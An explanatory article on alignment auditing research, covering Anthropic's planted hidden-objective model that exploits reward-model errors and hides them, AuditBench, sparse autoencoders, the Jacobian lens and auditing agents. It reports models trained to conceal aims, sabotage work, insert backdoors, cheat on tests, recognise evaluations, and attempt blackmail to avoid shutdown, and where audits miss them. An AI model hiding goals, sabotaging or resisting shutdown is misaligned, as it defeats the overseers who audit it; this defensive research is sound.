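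### Planting the aim

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors. The researchers invented 52 such errors. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives two examples. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it suited the dish, and to Python code with variable names written like "userName", although Python programmers usually write "user_name".

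In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the three stages of training and repeat them in a simpler form with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model first trained on made-up documents that described the errors. It then trained to exploit those errors in its answers. In the last stage, another model pressed it to reveal its hidden objective, and training favoured replies that did not. One of the 52 errors made concealment part of the objective, because reward models supposedly gave extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

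A model could also learn separate habits without learning the aim behind them. To check this, the researchers left five errors out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but never practised exploiting them. In the replication, training on 46 other errors made the model exploit those five more often too, which suggests it had learned something general.

### What the four teams found

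Four teams audited the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits take a few days.

One technique exposed the aim by having the model write the user's next message, because the concealment training had covered only what the model said as an assistant. This worked in only 1.2% of samples, so an auditor would need about 250 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Having the model continue a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour worked in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, neither method worked after the concealment training.

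Access to the training data probably helped a lot. The documents from the first stage describe the errors in plain language, so an auditor who found a few would have most of the answer. When Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, a tool that searches the training data by meaning and tools that examine the model's internal activity were key to solving it. If a model picked up such an aim by accident, its training data might contain no documents describing the aim.

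Four teams are too few to show how much access matters. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the weights and data. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. All four teams examined the same model, and each had either both the weights and the data or neither. The experiment shows that people can find a hidden aim of this kind, but not how often they would or which kind of access they need.

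### Sparse autoencoders

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations, and any one of these numbers usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

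x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is its reconstruction. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is its weight in the sum (never negative), and b is a constant. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations are (3, 4), b is zero and λ is 0.1. The first two directions can reproduce the activations exactly, in amounts of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 0.7. The third can do it alone, in an amount of 5, at a penalty of 0.5, so training favours the third. (An amount of 4.95 does very slightly better still, because the penalty rewards a small understatement.)

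Researchers name a direction by collecting the passages where it is most active and looking for what they have in common. A heatmap shows which parts of an input mattered, while a well-named direction can suggest how the model represented those parts.

One criticism is that many directions are hard to name. The loss rewards short, accurate sums but doesn't require a direction to mean anything. If the first direction in the example stood for chocolate and the second for baking, and the two often appeared together, the third would be a mixture of both that shortens the sum.

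Sheshadri and colleagues encountered this problem in their replication. They examined the 20 directions that were most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was also active when the model exploited the invented errors, for example by adding a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or urging people to vote. But in the original Llama it was mainly active on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, though also on text about AI, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have dismissed it. The researchers say they don't know whether finding it would have helped a team.

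In the method's defence, this autoencoder was trained on the original Llama, whereas the one in Anthropic's experiment was also trained on the invented documents. It is encouraging that a general-purpose autoencoder had any direction linking such different behaviours.

### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't properly repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore tested an AI agent on the same exercise, letting it question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

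Some of that gain may have come from having more attempts. If attempts were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of four succeeded, though something would still have to recognise the right answer. Anthropic also warns that it developed and tested the agents on the same puzzle.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with 56 altered versions of Llama. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hostility to AI regulation. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

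The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged that any of the ten was right. This is generous, since a human reader would have to follow up as many as nine false leads. The agent could always chat with the model, and most versions of it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
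|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Answers from a copy of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, another AI model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it.

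The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

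### Simple methods against interpretability tools

Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model. They helped most on one of the models hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified that model's behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 with an autoencoder, which pointed it towards government and regulation. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the simple prompting tools.

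Sheshadri and colleagues argue in partial defence that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the autoencoder found a direction for the input and output formats of programming contests. But the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have investigated further.

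This defence is plausible, but the results on the harder models weaken a common argument for inspecting a model's internals, which is that a model can hide an aim more easily in its answers than in its activations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the five tools that use internal activity did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than ordinary chat. An auditor with limited time should therefore start with varied prompting and use an autoencoder to suggest further questions.

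### Words the model is disposed to say

Anthropic researchers described another way to look inside in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer they compute

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

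Here h is the activity at that layer, and h_final is the activity at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. J measures how a small change in h affects h_final, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying h by J estimates h's effect on the last layer, and the model's own output step turns that estimate into a score for every word.

An older tool, the logit lens, skips J and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Suppose a model's last layer has two numbers. The first produces the word "cat" and the second produces "reward", and the later layers swap the two numbers. If the activity at a middle layer is (1, 0), the logit lens gives "cat", while the Jacobian lens accounts for the swap and gives "reward".

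The researchers tried the lens on the model from Marks's experiment. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the lens's top 25 words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they used the lens on a version of the model without the planted aim, and the logit lens found neither word in the model with it.

This is a clear result, but the researchers knew which words to look for. The other words near the top were mostly ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the answer might not have noticed "reward" among them. Comparing the list with one from an earlier version of the model would help, if the auditor had that version.

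The paper also reports that only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder directions lined up with the concepts that the lens can read. Most of the others recorded things like syntax, which rarely interest an auditor. But the lens is limited to single tokens, and the researchers suspect that some of the autoencoder's directions capture the model's concepts better than the lens does.

### Models trained to explain other models

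A list of words or directions still needs interpretation, so researchers are also training models to do the interpreting. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). Their score depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

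Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that auditing agents with this tool did better than agents without it on a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This matters because searching the data had been so useful in the earlier game. However, the training score measures how well the second model can use the explanation, so a fluent explanation could still mislead a person.

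AuditBench tested a related tool called an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was among the best tools that use internal activity, and it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the model hostile to regulation.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 28, 2026) presents a plan rather than results. Steinhardt works at Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Transluce wants to train an assistant model on the results of a very large number of experiments on another model, until it can predict how new experiments will turn out. A person could then ask, for example, when the other model deliberately performs badly. The assistant would turn the question into a short computer program and suggest cases that fit it, and the person could run the program to check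 them.

Steinhardt's example program gives the model the same 20 tasks twice, once with a note saying that they are a safety evaluation and once without it. A language model judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The program reports deliberate underperformance if the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the note.

Steinhardt argues that training data of this kind "can never be 'wrong'", because anyone can run the program and get the true output. But a true output can still be a poor answer to the question. Suppose the score difference on a single task varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 20 tasks then has a standard deviation of 3/√20 = 0.67, and a model that never underperforms on purpose will cross the 1.5-point threshold a little over 1% of the time. If the assistant searches 1,000 kinds of task, it will find about 13 that cross the threshold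 by chance. Running the program again with new tasks would expose most of these, so the plan needs the person's check at the end.

### A human auditor who read the transcripts

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own release audit (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations on these three and two harmless versions. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five versions correctly and was over 97% confident about each saboteur.

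Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but the evidence was lost when it summarised them. If 20 of 2,000 conversations score 9 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, which is close to that of a model that always scores 2. The auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

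He also missed that one saboteur, when researchers gave it the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Its training examples had come from a model told to commit sabotage, but the researchers had removed those instructions and the model's reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of subliminal learning.

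### From planted aims to unplanned ones

Auditors need planted aims to measure their success, because someone has to know what there was to find. But planted aims may be easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, while an aim that develops over a whole training run might be spread more widely. Their agent also knew that someone had planted a behaviour, which a real auditor can't assume.

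But some unplanned faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery, should be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to conceal them. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also found unplanned ones in Claude 4, such as a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in some conversations. The agent's success rate on Claude 4 is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of the model's unplanned behaviours.

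The Jacobian lens has also picked up signs of unplanned misbehaviour. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some software and invented one. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began inventing the bug, before its text mentioned any deception. Anyone who read on would have seen the invented bug, so this example is better evidence that the lens can explain misbehaviour than that it can discover it. The researchers also warn that the lens might not show a well-practised bad habit at all.

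### When an audit finds nothing

A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises the test. Anthropic researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and it never tried to in 180 attempts. In 71% of attempts, it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the model's internal activity linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. It still declined in 93% of attempts, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

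A model can suspect a test without saying so. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* reports that researchers found this in 7.6% of that model's interactions. More realistic audits should reduce such suspicion. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it is to tell Petri's conversations from real ones. Giving Petri real instructions, tools and code raised its realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. The audited model's rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits.

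Marks told VentureBeat that if the best auditors fail to find a hidden goal, "that will provide some assurance". How much depends on how often they find goals that exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 22% of such aims, as AuditBench's agent did on the hardest models, a clean result lowers the chance only to

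0.1 × 0.78 / (0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9) = 8%

A clean result from the best tool, which finds 58% of hidden aims overall, lowers the chance that the model has one to about 4.5%. A clean result from an audit that found 95% of them would lower it to about 0.6%.

Repeating the same audit helps less than one would expect from these figures, because each method tends to miss the same things every time. Using ordinary chat, AuditBench's agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely noticed when models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having those models write the user's next message exposed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained less strongly to conceal it.
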